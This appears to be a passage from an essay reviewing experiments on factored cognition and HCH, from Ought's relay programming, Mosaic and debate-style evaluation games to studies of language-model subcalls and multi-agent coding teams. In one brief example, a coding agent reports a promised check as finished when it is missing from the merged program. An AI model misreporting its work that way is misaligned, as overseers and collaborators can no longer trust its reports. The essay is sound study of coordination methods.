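Shah and Wentworth had fairly similar views on small groups. Shah pictured a coalition of Rohins doing much better than a single Rohin, as long as they had time to learn and adapt a protocol. Wentworth thought that a small team of Johns would do far better than he could alone, and that a large supply of Johns would also be fine, mainly because they wouldn't use very many of the copies.

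## What happened when people worked on isolated parts?

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought in which volunteers tried to write computer programs in relay. The programs were meant to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need both an insight and some working code. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player read the problem and had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and start on the code. Each new player then took over the document and the code for ten minutes, until someone got the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

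The relay's 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. The organisers thought that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Together, the players spent an average of 72 minutes on each, which would often have been enough for one person. But they spread their time very unevenly. Some problems got only a few turns, while one got 41.

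### Forty-one players and one wrong line

The problem with 41 turns, Pandigital Step Numbers, involves numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9, so the program had to track which digits a number already had. One line wrongly marked the number's first digit as missing. The players made a lot of progress on the rest of the problem, but the bad line was still there when the last player finished, after almost seven hours of work.

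The rules let every player change any line of the program, which is more freedom than a node in weak HCH has over its siblings' answers. But players didn't have time to understand a long program well enough to see what was wrong with it. One participant remarked that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code. On a few problems, this participant spent the whole ten minutes reading what earlier players had tried, in one case a ten-page document.

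The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. For one problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime. A programmer can do that in ten minutes without knowing what the test is for, just as the worker on 50 × 5019 doesn't need to know about 351.

The bug is relevant to methods that let workers revise earlier answers, because these work only if someone can tell which answer to change. In the conference example, a worker could tell from a few numbers, but 41 programmers in a row couldn't tell from the code. The bug isn't an example of two parts that each need the other's answer, since the correct line was the same whatever later players did.

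Other problems went better. Three players solved Prize Strings by building quickly on each other's work, and the relay's answer to A Scoop of Blancmange was wrong by only 0.00000001. Players also began to do some of a manager's work without being asked. They labelled their notes so that others could see what to skip, and on at least one messy problem they used several turns to tidy the document and write out next steps. Ought (2018) recommended this in a progress update that December, along with writing tests for each part of the program.

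The relay is weak evidence about question trees, though, because it was a chain. Players could read the whole problem, and nobody received a separate subquestion unless an earlier player had written one into the notes. Players were also inexperienced, and Ought found that people needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave the work in good order for the next person. Some of them couldn't have solved the problems alone either, so a failure might have had nothing to do with splitting up the work. The organisers never had similar programmers solve the same problems alone for comparison. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

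### Reading questions in a real tree

Ought's web app Mosaic came closer to HCH. It showed each participant one workspace at a time, containing a question to answer or split. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

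Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time, but the sessions didn't test that.

Ought had planned for a human manager to hand out the work, but this was harder than expected. The developers instead wrote a scheduler that kept two people from working in the same workspace and ensured that subquestions were answered before anyone returned to the parent. The scheduler replaced the manager for scheduling, but it didn't help anyone notice when two subquestions conflicted.

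Some of the difficulties came from the set-up. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text a worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Participants also hadn't settled on shared rules, such as whether to use up a time budget or return what they didn't need. Ought wanted a mostly stable group that could practise together. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that these sessions hadn't reached the hardest part.

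### Checking an answer instead of producing it

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation, in which participants produce an answer piece by piece, to factored evaluation, in which they split up the work of judging proposed answers. For instance, a participant decides whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to a question about the nouns in a sentence, instead of listing the nouns.

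Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Producing anything interesting took extremely large trees. If experts or trained models can already write good answers, there is little point in rebuilding that ability from small pieces. Judgements are also more useful for training a model that can't copy people exactly, because they show which of its attempts are better. Finally, checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku.

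The Sudoku also illustrates why mutual dependence should be less of a problem for evaluating an answer than for finding one. While you fill in the grid, the right digit for one cell depends on the digits in other cells, which depend on it in turn. Once the grid is full, you can check it with 27 separate questions, one for each row, column and box, such as "Does this row contain every digit from 1 to 9?" A different person could answer each question without knowing about the others.

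The conference plan works the same way. If someone proposes the medium venue with the good programme, one worker can check that their costs, 50 each, fit within the budget, and another can check that the venue is large enough. The proposal fixes the choices that the two parts share, so each check is like a conditional question with the condition filled in, and the root question covers one plan instead of all the possible ones.

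However, the large venue with the basic programme passes the same checks and is worth only 12. A proper Sudoku has one solution, so a grid that passes must be right, but a conference can have several workable plans. To reject the plan worth 12, the judge needs someone to propose the one worth 16. Factored evaluation thus leaves the hardest coordination to whoever writes the proposals. The judge also has to know what to check, and someone at the root who doesn't know about the kitchen's closing time won't ask about it.

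Ought tested evaluation with a game about music reviews. A judge had to decide which of two experts was honestly describing a review's opinion. The other expert was trying to deceive the judge, though all quotations had to be genuine. Both experts had read the review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each started a new round in which a different judge chose between two answers.

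These trees became large too. In one, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer at the root. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the others, so that games could finish. By October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that the method worked reliably, and it no longer expected players to discover good strategies just by trying to win.

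### One step of an argument at a time

Ought's next study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was smaller and easier to score. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that might undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotes, while another saw the main claim and was told to assume all the subclaims were true.

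At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined their estimates and accepted the main claim only if every step passed, so a single weak step was enough to reject it. They also tried a shorter version in which quotes supported the main claim directly, and a version with no evidence at all. These were the results at the settings that worked best for each version:

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
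|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% (only two claims) | 8% |
| The claim and quotes | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 69% | 91% | 42% |

The analysis of the longest version covered 49 arguments, with 24 true claims and 25 false ones, so rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The judges did better than that and accepted only one false claim. But the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each version. With other settings, accuracy on the longest version fell to 59% or 55%. The researchers also couldn't show that arguments with subclaims did better than quotes alone, which matters because factored cognition depends on deeper trees achieving more than shallow ones.

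Much of the trouble came from judges disagreeing widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average gave most claims, even false ones, more than a 50% chance of being true. The best settings for the longest version compensated by using almost the lowest estimate for each step, so one sceptical judge could be enough to defeat an argument.

Some of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. Anyone who had read the review would know that they were in their twenties, partly because one was a college graduate. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full review, Ought describes such cases as

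*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

which means that the claim looks fairly likely from the quote alone and very unlikely once you know the rest. The second expert could answer only with quotes totalling 200 characters, while the evidence against the claim could be scattered across a review of 5,000. A pointer would have let judges open the review, but they might have had to read most of it.

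True claims could fail for a similar reason. One review praised a film by describing a series of small humiliations its heroine suffers. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but you can't tell much about whether the film is good from any single sentence. In these cases the meaning of each part depends on the others, so mutual dependence can return when people evaluate a piece of writing. A larger tree might help, as Ought hoped, if someone can find subclaims that capture the paragraph's effect.

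Other errors had little to do with isolation. In some arguments, the subclaims didn't quite support the main claim, and the judges missed this even though they could see both. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to many of the rejections of true claims. No group of judges saw a complete argument with its subclaims, so the study can't separate the effect of splitting an argument from the difficulty of judging it whole. The same people also wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they knew the experiment's purpose.

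Ought hoped to go on to trees five levels deep and collections of books. The next items on its list of factored cognition work, from September 2022, are tools for writing programs that call language models.

### Crowds that could change the plan

Researchers who study paid online work also ran into this problem. Crowdsourcing platforms let a client split a job among people who have never met, usually through a workflow, which is a fixed sequence of small tasks that the client designs in advance. Workflows work well when the parts of a job are independent, as in labelling pictures of galaxies. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) extended workflows to design and engineering by hiring experts and linking their tasks through planned handoffs.

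Some of the same researchers then tried flash teams on more open-ended projects, and the teams "kept failing". *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) explains that nobody could work out all the tasks beforehand. The researchers therefore built a system called Foundry that organised workers by role, team and rank. Any worker could copy the current plan, edit it and send the changes to the person one level up, who decided whether to accept them. Workers could also talk to each other by text and video.

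Three leaders from outside the research group each got a budget and six weeks. One leader's organisation built an app that lets ambulance crews send reports ahead to a hospital, another made a storytelling card game, and the third built a website for planning workshops. Together the organisations employed 93 online workers for 3,261 hours. All three met their goals, and independent experts rated the results acceptable.

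The organisations revised their plans often, making 566 changes to tasks, teams and roles, with a median of four a day in each organisation. Team leads, the middle managers, proposed 68% of the changes. Leaders and ordinary workers proposed the rest, but the paper's text and table differ on which group proposed 22% and which 9%. In a question tree, team leads would be nodes between the root and the bottom, which in weak HCH disappear after one answer.

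Some changes corrected how the leaders had divided the work. The card game's leaders hired twelve poets to write a short poem for each card, then realised that they wanted the poems to have a consistent tone. They hired another poet to turn the poems into a coherent set, so the original twelve didn't need to negotiate with each other. This is the same solution as giving the venue and the programme to one worker, and it was practical because one person could read all the poems.

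The ambulance project needed deeper changes. Its leader showed an early version to local users and learned from their comments that the design didn't suit the most serious injuries. He sketched a new one, and the team leads added 15 tasks for design, programming and testing. The leader couldn't have written this requirement into the original tasks, because he learned about it only after people had built something that users could try.

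Foundry was too slow for some coordination. Workers fixing bugs stopped updating the official task list and agreed in real time on who would fix what. The relay players who inherited the bad line had a chat for discussing strategy, but they couldn't keep up a conversation like that with the people who had written the code in the ten minutes they had.

The flash organisations show that strangers can do complex work online when they can change the plan, but the researchers didn't run matching groups with fixed plans, so we can't tell how much the changes contributed. The failed flash teams come closest to a comparison, but the paper gives no figures for them, and they differed from flash organisations in several ways. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied fixed workflows directly and found that they hindered complex work in which people needed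 to revise what they were doing.

In *Mechanical Novel*, Kim, Sterman and colleagues (2016) had Mechanical Turk workers write short stories in a loop. The workers reflected on the draft and chose a high-level goal for improving it, then broke that goal into small editing tasks. Their stories were better than those from a workflow that also revised drafts in repeated rounds. Since both methods allowed revision, the advantage probably came from deciding what the whole story needed before anyone edited a part. A worker without context can make one of those edits, but someone has to look at the whole story to choose the goal.

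### Would copies of Hugh do better?

The dispute over whether human institutions are good evidence about HCH also applies to these experiments, and many of the failures would be less likely among Hugh's copies. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) cites research in which about 30% of online workers' output was low quality, and notes that small changes in the instructions affect their responses. The relay players varied a lot in skill and had little reason to trust code written by strangers. But in the thought experiment behind factored cognition, every helper is as capable and motivated as you are.

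Copies could also practise a protocol. A good rule for the relay would have been to test every part of the program on a small case with a known answer. A worker could check whether the code records all the digits of 10 without knowing the larger problem, and that test might well have exposed the line that defeated 41 players. The bug is therefore fairly weak evidence against HCH, although someone would still have had to think of the test.

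The extra time also matters less for HCH. Taking twelve times as long to answer a reading question is a serious drawback for a company, but HCH has unlimited labour. Even the relay, with its 103 volunteers, was tiny by comparison, and some problems might be solvable only with trees far larger than any that people could run. So the factored cognition hypothesis could still be true, but experiments of this size can't confirm it.

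Practice and extra labour would have done less for the ambulance app. Its leader had to revise the design after learning something from users, and copies of him would have known no more about serious injuries than he did. A tree would have to either start again with the new requirement written into every question or reopen the parts it affected. The film reviews set a different kind of limit, because a thousand copies of one careful reader, shown only the words "slumming brats", would all make the same guess about the characters' ages.

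## What happens when language models answer the parts?

Language models come closer than volunteers to being copies of one person. Every copy of a model has the same skills, and a program can control exactly which words each copy reads. This makes the effects of isolation easier to see, because no worker is less able than another. The early experiments mostly used tasks whose parts hardly depended on each other. Many of the later ones use agents, which are models that can also take actions, such as searching the web or editing code. Some of these agents have worked on tasks whose parts can conflict.

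### Puzzles and novels

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used iterated amplification to train a small neural network on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a rule moves each of the numbers 1 to 64 to a new position, and the network has to work out where a number ends up after up to 64 moves. You can find its position after 32 moves and start from there for the other 32, so the second step depends on the result of the first. In another puzzle, the network has to find a total over all the six-digit binary patterns that match a description. You can add up the patterns that start with 0 and those that start with 1 separately, because neither total depends on the other.

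A third puzzle is to find the distance between two points in a 64-point network. Splitting the path at a midpoint would make the two halves depend on each other, as in Savitch's recursion. You can avoid this by asking how far the destination is from each point one step away from the start.

A short program split the questions and combined the answers, and a second network learned to imitate it. Each copy of the main network could see the whole puzzle and its own question, but not the other subquestions. Christiano and colleagues left out the part of the network that would let the questions influence each other, because they thought the questions "ought to be independent".

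The network learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of example answers. However, Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. They also thought the trained network might solve a puzzle as a whole, because puzzles were split only during training.

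*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to whole novels. A version of GPT-3 summarised small sections, then summarised those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. People could judge the model's work quickly without having read the book. The final summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of books they were as good as summaries written by people.

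The text of a novel is fixed, but good summaries of its parts can still depend on each other. Suppose a character finds a key in chapter 2 and uses it to open a safe in chapter 30. The summary of chapter 2 should mention the key only if the summary of chapter 30 mentions the safe, and mentioning the safe will confuse readers unless the earlier summary mentioned the key. A parent that combines the two summaries can delete the mention of the key if it turns out not to matter, but if the first summary left the key out, the parent can't add it back without returning to the text.

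### One context or several

The cost of isolation is easier to measure when the same model answers the same questions both ways. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* makes this comparison, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. When the subquestions had separate contexts, a final call read the original question with all the answers. The results below also include ordinary chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step without splitting the question:

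| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading prompts | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The middle two rows measure how much the final answer changes when researchers cut or corrupt the written reasoning. Higher numbers are better here because they suggest the model used the reasoning it wrote down. The last row measures how far features such as a user's suggested answer mislead the model, so numbers closer to zero are better.

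Separate contexts reduced accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average. The loss ranged from 2 points on questions about common misconceptions to 5 points on questions that need several unstated steps. But the reasoning was more faithful on all three measures.

Splitting the question protected the model from misleading prompts only when the model answered each subquestion without seeing the original prompt. When it answered the subquestions in one context, it did worse on this measure than with ordinary chain of thought.

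The two ways of splitting the question also differed in when the model planned. Within a single context, it wrote a subquestion, answered it and then chose the next. With separate contexts, it wrote a list of subquestions first and revised the list as answers came back. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from planning subquestions in batches.

The subquestions in this study were either pooled or sequential. Pooled subquestions can be answered independently. For example, one test question asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, and a worker can count one band's members without knowing anything about the other band. When a sequential subquestion needed an earlier answer, the model put a reference where that answer would go and filled it in once the answer was available. The procedure first answered the subquestions that contained no references.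 If two subquestions had referred to each other, neither could have been answered until the model rewrote one of them.

So isolation lowered scores by nearly 4 points even on questions that needed little coordination, possibly because workers didn't know what their answers were for. Another of the study's example questions is whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. A worker asked only for the size of a Great Dane might give its weight in pounds while another gives the pouch's depth in inches, and the parent couldn't compare the two. Stating the purpose in each question would help, as it would have helped the people who counted YouTube views three times.

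### Comparing every item with every other

Some problems seem impossible to split because every part has to be compared with every other part. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests one of these. Its system is a working version of Ought's pointers, in which the root sees only the text's length and a short extract, and a programming environment holds the rest. The root writes code to cut the text into pieces, send them to other model calls and store the answers.

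In the main experiments, GPT-5 was the root and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, answered the subcalls. Each subcall started with the text the root's code gave it, and the root combined the answers. One task, OOLONG, involves labelling the entries in a long list and combining the labels. Another, OOLONG-Pairs, has 20 questions that each depend on nearly every pair of entries. The scores below are out of 100, and on OOLONG-Pairs both wrong answers and omissions lower the score.

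| System | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the whole list | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Root with code but no subcalls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of subcalls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The rise from 0.1 to 76.0 is weaker evidence than it looks that trees can handle tightly connected problems, because the pairs aren't reciprocally interdependent. Suppose the list has 200 entries and you want every pair that belongs to the same category. There are 19,900 pairs but only 200 entries to categorize, and the category of one entry doesn't depend on any other entry. The root can therefore ask 200 context-free questions and let a program compare the answers.

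*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses the same task, and the instructions for one of its systems spell out this method of classifying the records, computing the pairs and writing the complete list. In that system, the root can read only 6 kilobytes at a time, while a sub-agent can read up to 96, so the root has to leave most of the reading to sub-agents.

More than half of GPT-5's improvement on pairs came without subcalls. The ability to write code raised its score from 0.1 to 43.9. Subcalls added another 32 points, which is still a lot, but GPT-5 used them mostly to read the entries.

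The benefit of deeper trees is less certain. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tried to reproduce the results with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Deeper recursion severely reduced performance, because the models made redundant calls and stopped following the required format. That study used OOLONG and a simple search task, but not the pairs. In the original results for OOLONG, going from one level to three added only 2 points. The best evidence for depth therefore comes from one combination of models on 20 questions, which is weak support for a hypothesis that depends on deep trees.

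Zhang and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to be a better root. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting up and managing other tasks. Its results improved by a median of 28% across four tests. They focused on the root because they thought answering a subcall takes roughly the same skills as general reasoning. This training is a modest version of the preparation Saunders and Shah had in mind, using examples instead of a manual.

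### With and without a coordinator

If the root only has to collect answers, it has little to coordinate. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how much a coordinator adds. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

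In an independent team, the agents did not communicate, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator divided the work, read the results and could go back to the agents for more rounds. Decentralised teams had no coordinator, but their members could all exchange messages. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct messages between members.

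An earlier version of the study, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gives results for each task. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | No change |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
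| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The centralised team did better than the independent team on five of the six tasks. The exception was command-line work, where each combination had only 20 problems, so chance could explain much of the difference.

An independent team is a poor model of weak HCH, because even the simplest root in weak HCH reads the answers and decides what to do with them. A centralised team is closer to strong HCH, since its coordinator can consult the same agents again. Comparing the two teams gives good evidence that someone should consider all the answers together, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from having a parent and how much comes from follow-up questions.

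Financial analysis suited teams because it divides naturally. One agent could look into regulation and news, another read a company's official filings, and a third assess its operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. No agent had to revise its findings in light of another's.

The Minecraft task went badly for a different reason. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto a crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check what materials were available and a third do the crafting. The second agent's check was unnecessary because every agent could already see the materials. The steps were sequential and one agent could do them all in three turns, so the team spent its effort coordinating work that didn't need to be divided.

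The fixed budget made this worse. Across all the tasks, centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so each turn got a smaller share of the budget. Fixing the budget gives the right comparison for someone deciding how to use a given amount of computing. But HCH gives every copy of Hugh the full amount of time, so these losses don't show that a tree with unlimited labour would do worse than one person.

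The earlier version also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the text that agents produced while working, to measure the extra work caused by failures of coordination. Failure rates differed much less. On average, single agents failed at 53% of tasks, independent teams at 63% and centralised teams at 54%, so an independent team was about 1.2 times as likely to fail as a single agent.

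The rate at which agents overlooked something the work had already established was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised teams. Coordinators seem to have caught many of these omissions when they combined the results, much as a root can notice that two costs together exceed the budget.

For all three companies' models, web research teams with capable workers and a weaker coordinator did better than teams with a capable coordinator and weaker workers. But web research mainly requires finding the right page, so there is little to reconcile. I wouldn't expect the same result if the workers had to design parts that fit together.

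According to the journal version, the best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent already did. In the earlier version, extra agents were unlikely to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations (94%) on the two software tasks. It isn't exact, since decentralised teams did 6% better than single agents on office work, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule, not a universal principle.

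All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so single agents have probably crossed this threshold on more tasks since then. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* reports a later comparison that supports this. In a simulated test of decisions about a Mars rover, a team of several specialist calls passed their answers to a final call. With GPT-5.5, the team took 36 seconds and about 3,200 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per case, while a single agent took 6 seconds and about 550 tokens. The team's results were no better overall. It used about five times as many tokens as the single agent with the older GPT-4o and almost six times as many with GPT-5.5, so the newer model didn't reduce the relative token use of coordination.

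### Two agents and one program

Unlike those tasks, the 652 programming tasks in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) were designed around parts that each need the other's answer. Two agents start with the same program, and each has to add a different feature. For example, one agent has to make images editable in the code that stores data, while the other adds a backup function to the same code. Each agent sees the original program, the description of its own feature and any messages from its partner, but not its partner's instructions or changes.

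The two agents have no parent. When both finish, software merges their changes, and a small model resolves trivial differences such as formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. The researchers first wrote a program containing all the features in each group, so they knew the features could work together. But when people wrote the features separately, the two solutions conflicted in 77% of tasks.

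The agents are in the same position as the plumber and the cabinet-maker, except that the agents can exchange messages. The best way for one agent to write its feature depends on how its partner writes the other. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, says in Stanford HAI's article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best agents "lose nearly half their capability" when they share work.

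Agents spent as much as 20% of their steps communicating, but their success rate was not significantly different without messages. Messages did make the changes easier to merge. The agents could divide the program between them, for instance by agreeing which lines each would edit, but their features often still didn't work together.

The conference had the same two kinds of dependence. Lines of code are like the budget, because the agents can't both have the same ones, and they can divide them up using a few numbers. Making the features compatible is like matching the programme to the venue. In one failed task, the agents agreed exactly where each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use, so the parts they built didn't fit together.

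Pairs of agents made conflicting changes 29% of the time when an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 52% otherwise. The difference appeared in seven of eight groups of tasks ranked by difficulty, so it probably isn't just because agents made plans for easier tasks. But the researchers didn't assign which agents would plan, so planning may not have caused all of the improvement.

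Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand to find their causes. In 42%, one agent had described its work clearly and the other had carried on as if that work didn't exist. One agent, for example, wrote that it would use a function its partner was adding, then wrote its code as though the function wouldn't be there. In another 32%, an agent hadn't done what it had told its partner it would do. One agent announced a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as finished, but the check wasn't in the merged program. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

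The researchers conclude that the agents lack social intelligence. They may be right, but the experiment also made coordination unusually hard because the agents couldn't see each other's changes, as programmers normally can, and had to rely on each other's descriptions. An agent could have found the missing check in seconds by opening its partner's file. The researchers suggest that agents paste in the exact form of any function they promise and test the combined program before they finish.

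They also contrast their result with human teams, which they say usually gain from extra members, but they didn't give these tasks to human pairs. The relay experiment showed that people can also struggle when they have to build on a stranger's code.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate was 69% with two agents, 47% with three and 30% with four. These tasks were evidently easier than most, since pairs usually succeeded. If each extra agent also brings an extra feature, some of this decline would happen even if the agents had no trouble working together, because more features have to succeed. If every feature had the same, independent chance of success, a 69% rate for two features would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were well below these, which suggests that larger groups had more trouble fitting their work together.

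For question trees, the study supports giving two linked jobs to one worker when that worker can manage both. It doesn't test what a parent could do when the combined job is too large. A root that saw both features could have decided on the shared function first and included it in both questions, or asked how each agent would build its feature under two or three designs.

In some of the successful pairs, which had no parent, one agent proposed a few complete plans that specified what each of them would do, and the other chose one. This turned an open-ended negotiation into a choice from a short list, just as the conference root chose between complete plans for each venue. The researchers rarely saw this, but it worked without any special instructions.

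Agents may also coordinate badly because they don't help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests this in a game where every agent is told to help and loses nothing by helping. Across eight widely used models, the more capable ones weren't reliably more cooperative. Explicit rules for working together roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill, and small rewards for sharing improved those that were able to help but didn't. This somewhat supports Shah's view that a better protocol could make a large difference. It also weakens an assumption that Wei Dai could make about copies of Hugh, because models told to pursue the same goal don't necessarily share what they know.

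### Ten agents with one signal

CooperBench lets its agents message each other but gives them no common signal. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) does the reverse. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each choose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't send messages, see each other's numbers, or find out how many others there are. No parent assigns the numbers or changes them afterwards.

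This task involves almost nothing but reciprocal interdependence, because the right number for any agent depends entirely on what the other nine choose. Suppose the target is 63. If everyone chooses 10, the total is 100, which is too high. If they all drop to 5, it is 50, which is too low. They might then all try 7, for a total of 70, and then 6, for a total of 60. As long as all ten choose the same whole number, the total is a multiple of 10 and can't be 63. They need to choose different numbers, for example with seven agents choosing 6 and three choosing 7.

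The signal resembles the price that the conference root used to keep its workers within budget. That price worked because the venue worker and the programme worker had different options, so they responded to it differently. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same adjustment and collectively overshoot. This would be a particular problem for HCH, whose machine always gives the same answer to the same question. If the root asked ten copies of Hugh "What number do you choose?", it would get the same number ten times. The root would have to make the questions different, perhaps by giving each copy a different ID number.

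To make the agents differ, Riedl gave each agent in 200 groups a persona, with a name, occupation and personality. In another 200 groups, he gave the agents personas and also told them to think about what the other agents might do. A further 200 groups had neither personas nor this instruction. The personas had some effect on behaviour. One agent, for example, explained its opening guess by its experience of "corraling cattle". Agents that also received the instruction settled into more distinct and stable roles, and their choices fitted together better.

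However, the overall success rate didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. A further analysis suggested that the extra instruction helped indirectly by making the agents' choices more complementary, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Riedl mainly aimed to measure coordination, and he didn't compare the groups with a single agent. His results show that a prompt can change how agents coordinate, but not that it makes them much better at the task.

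In earlier trials with groups of 3 to 15, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. More randomness in the agents' choices improved the odds, probably because it stopped them from all moving together. Human groups can solve the same game reliably by taking on different roles. For instance, if nine people keep their numbers at 6, the tenth can search alone for the 9 still needed, because the other numbers no longer change.

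A root could arrange this immediately by telling nine workers to keep their numbers, or by choosing all ten numbers itself and using the feedback to narrow down the total. The difficulty comes from making ten workers adjust at once when none can see what the others are doing.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging between totals that were too high and too low. Some agents running Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback, partly by working out what the other agents would expect them to do. The conference workers could get stuck in the same way when they asked copies about each other's choices.

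## Does interdependence theory predict where question trees fail?

Thompson's categories suggest that trees of context-free calls should do well on pooled work. On sequential work, the parent should have to ask its questions in the right order. On reciprocal work, the trees should fail unless something reconciles the parts. The conference example fits these predictions, but only because its numbers were chosen to fit. To test them on other work, someone has to classify each task before seeing how the tree does, because the predictions can never be wrong if a task is called reciprocal because the tree failed on it.

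*When Coordination Is Avoidable*, by Harang Ju of Johns Hopkins University's business school, offers the most direct way to classify tasks in advance. Ju asks whether new information can force someone to withdraw a conclusion, whereas Thompson asked whose work depends on whose. Ju's test comes from distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by sending messages that can arrive late or out of order.

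### Deadlocks and garbage

Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, use two routine jobs to show why withdrawal matters. The first is detecting deadlocks, in which two database operations each wait for the other to finish. If several machines run the database, each may have a record of only some of the waits. The machines can share their records, and the first to find a complete circle of waits can report a deadlock immediately, because no later record can remove the circle.

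The other job is garbage collection, in which machines delete stored objects that no running program can reach. One machine may find no route to an object and classify it as garbage, but another may report a route a moment later. Before deleting anything, the first machine must confirm that it has received reports from all the others.

Finding deadlocks is a monotone task, because new information can add to earlier conclusions but never forces anyone to withdraw one. Let *P*(*S*) be the set of conclusions that a program *P* draws from the information *S*. The program is monotone if

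*S* ⊆ *T* implies *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*)

so that someone with more information still reaches every earlier conclusion. According to the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), machines can carry out a program consistently without coordination if and only if it is monotone.

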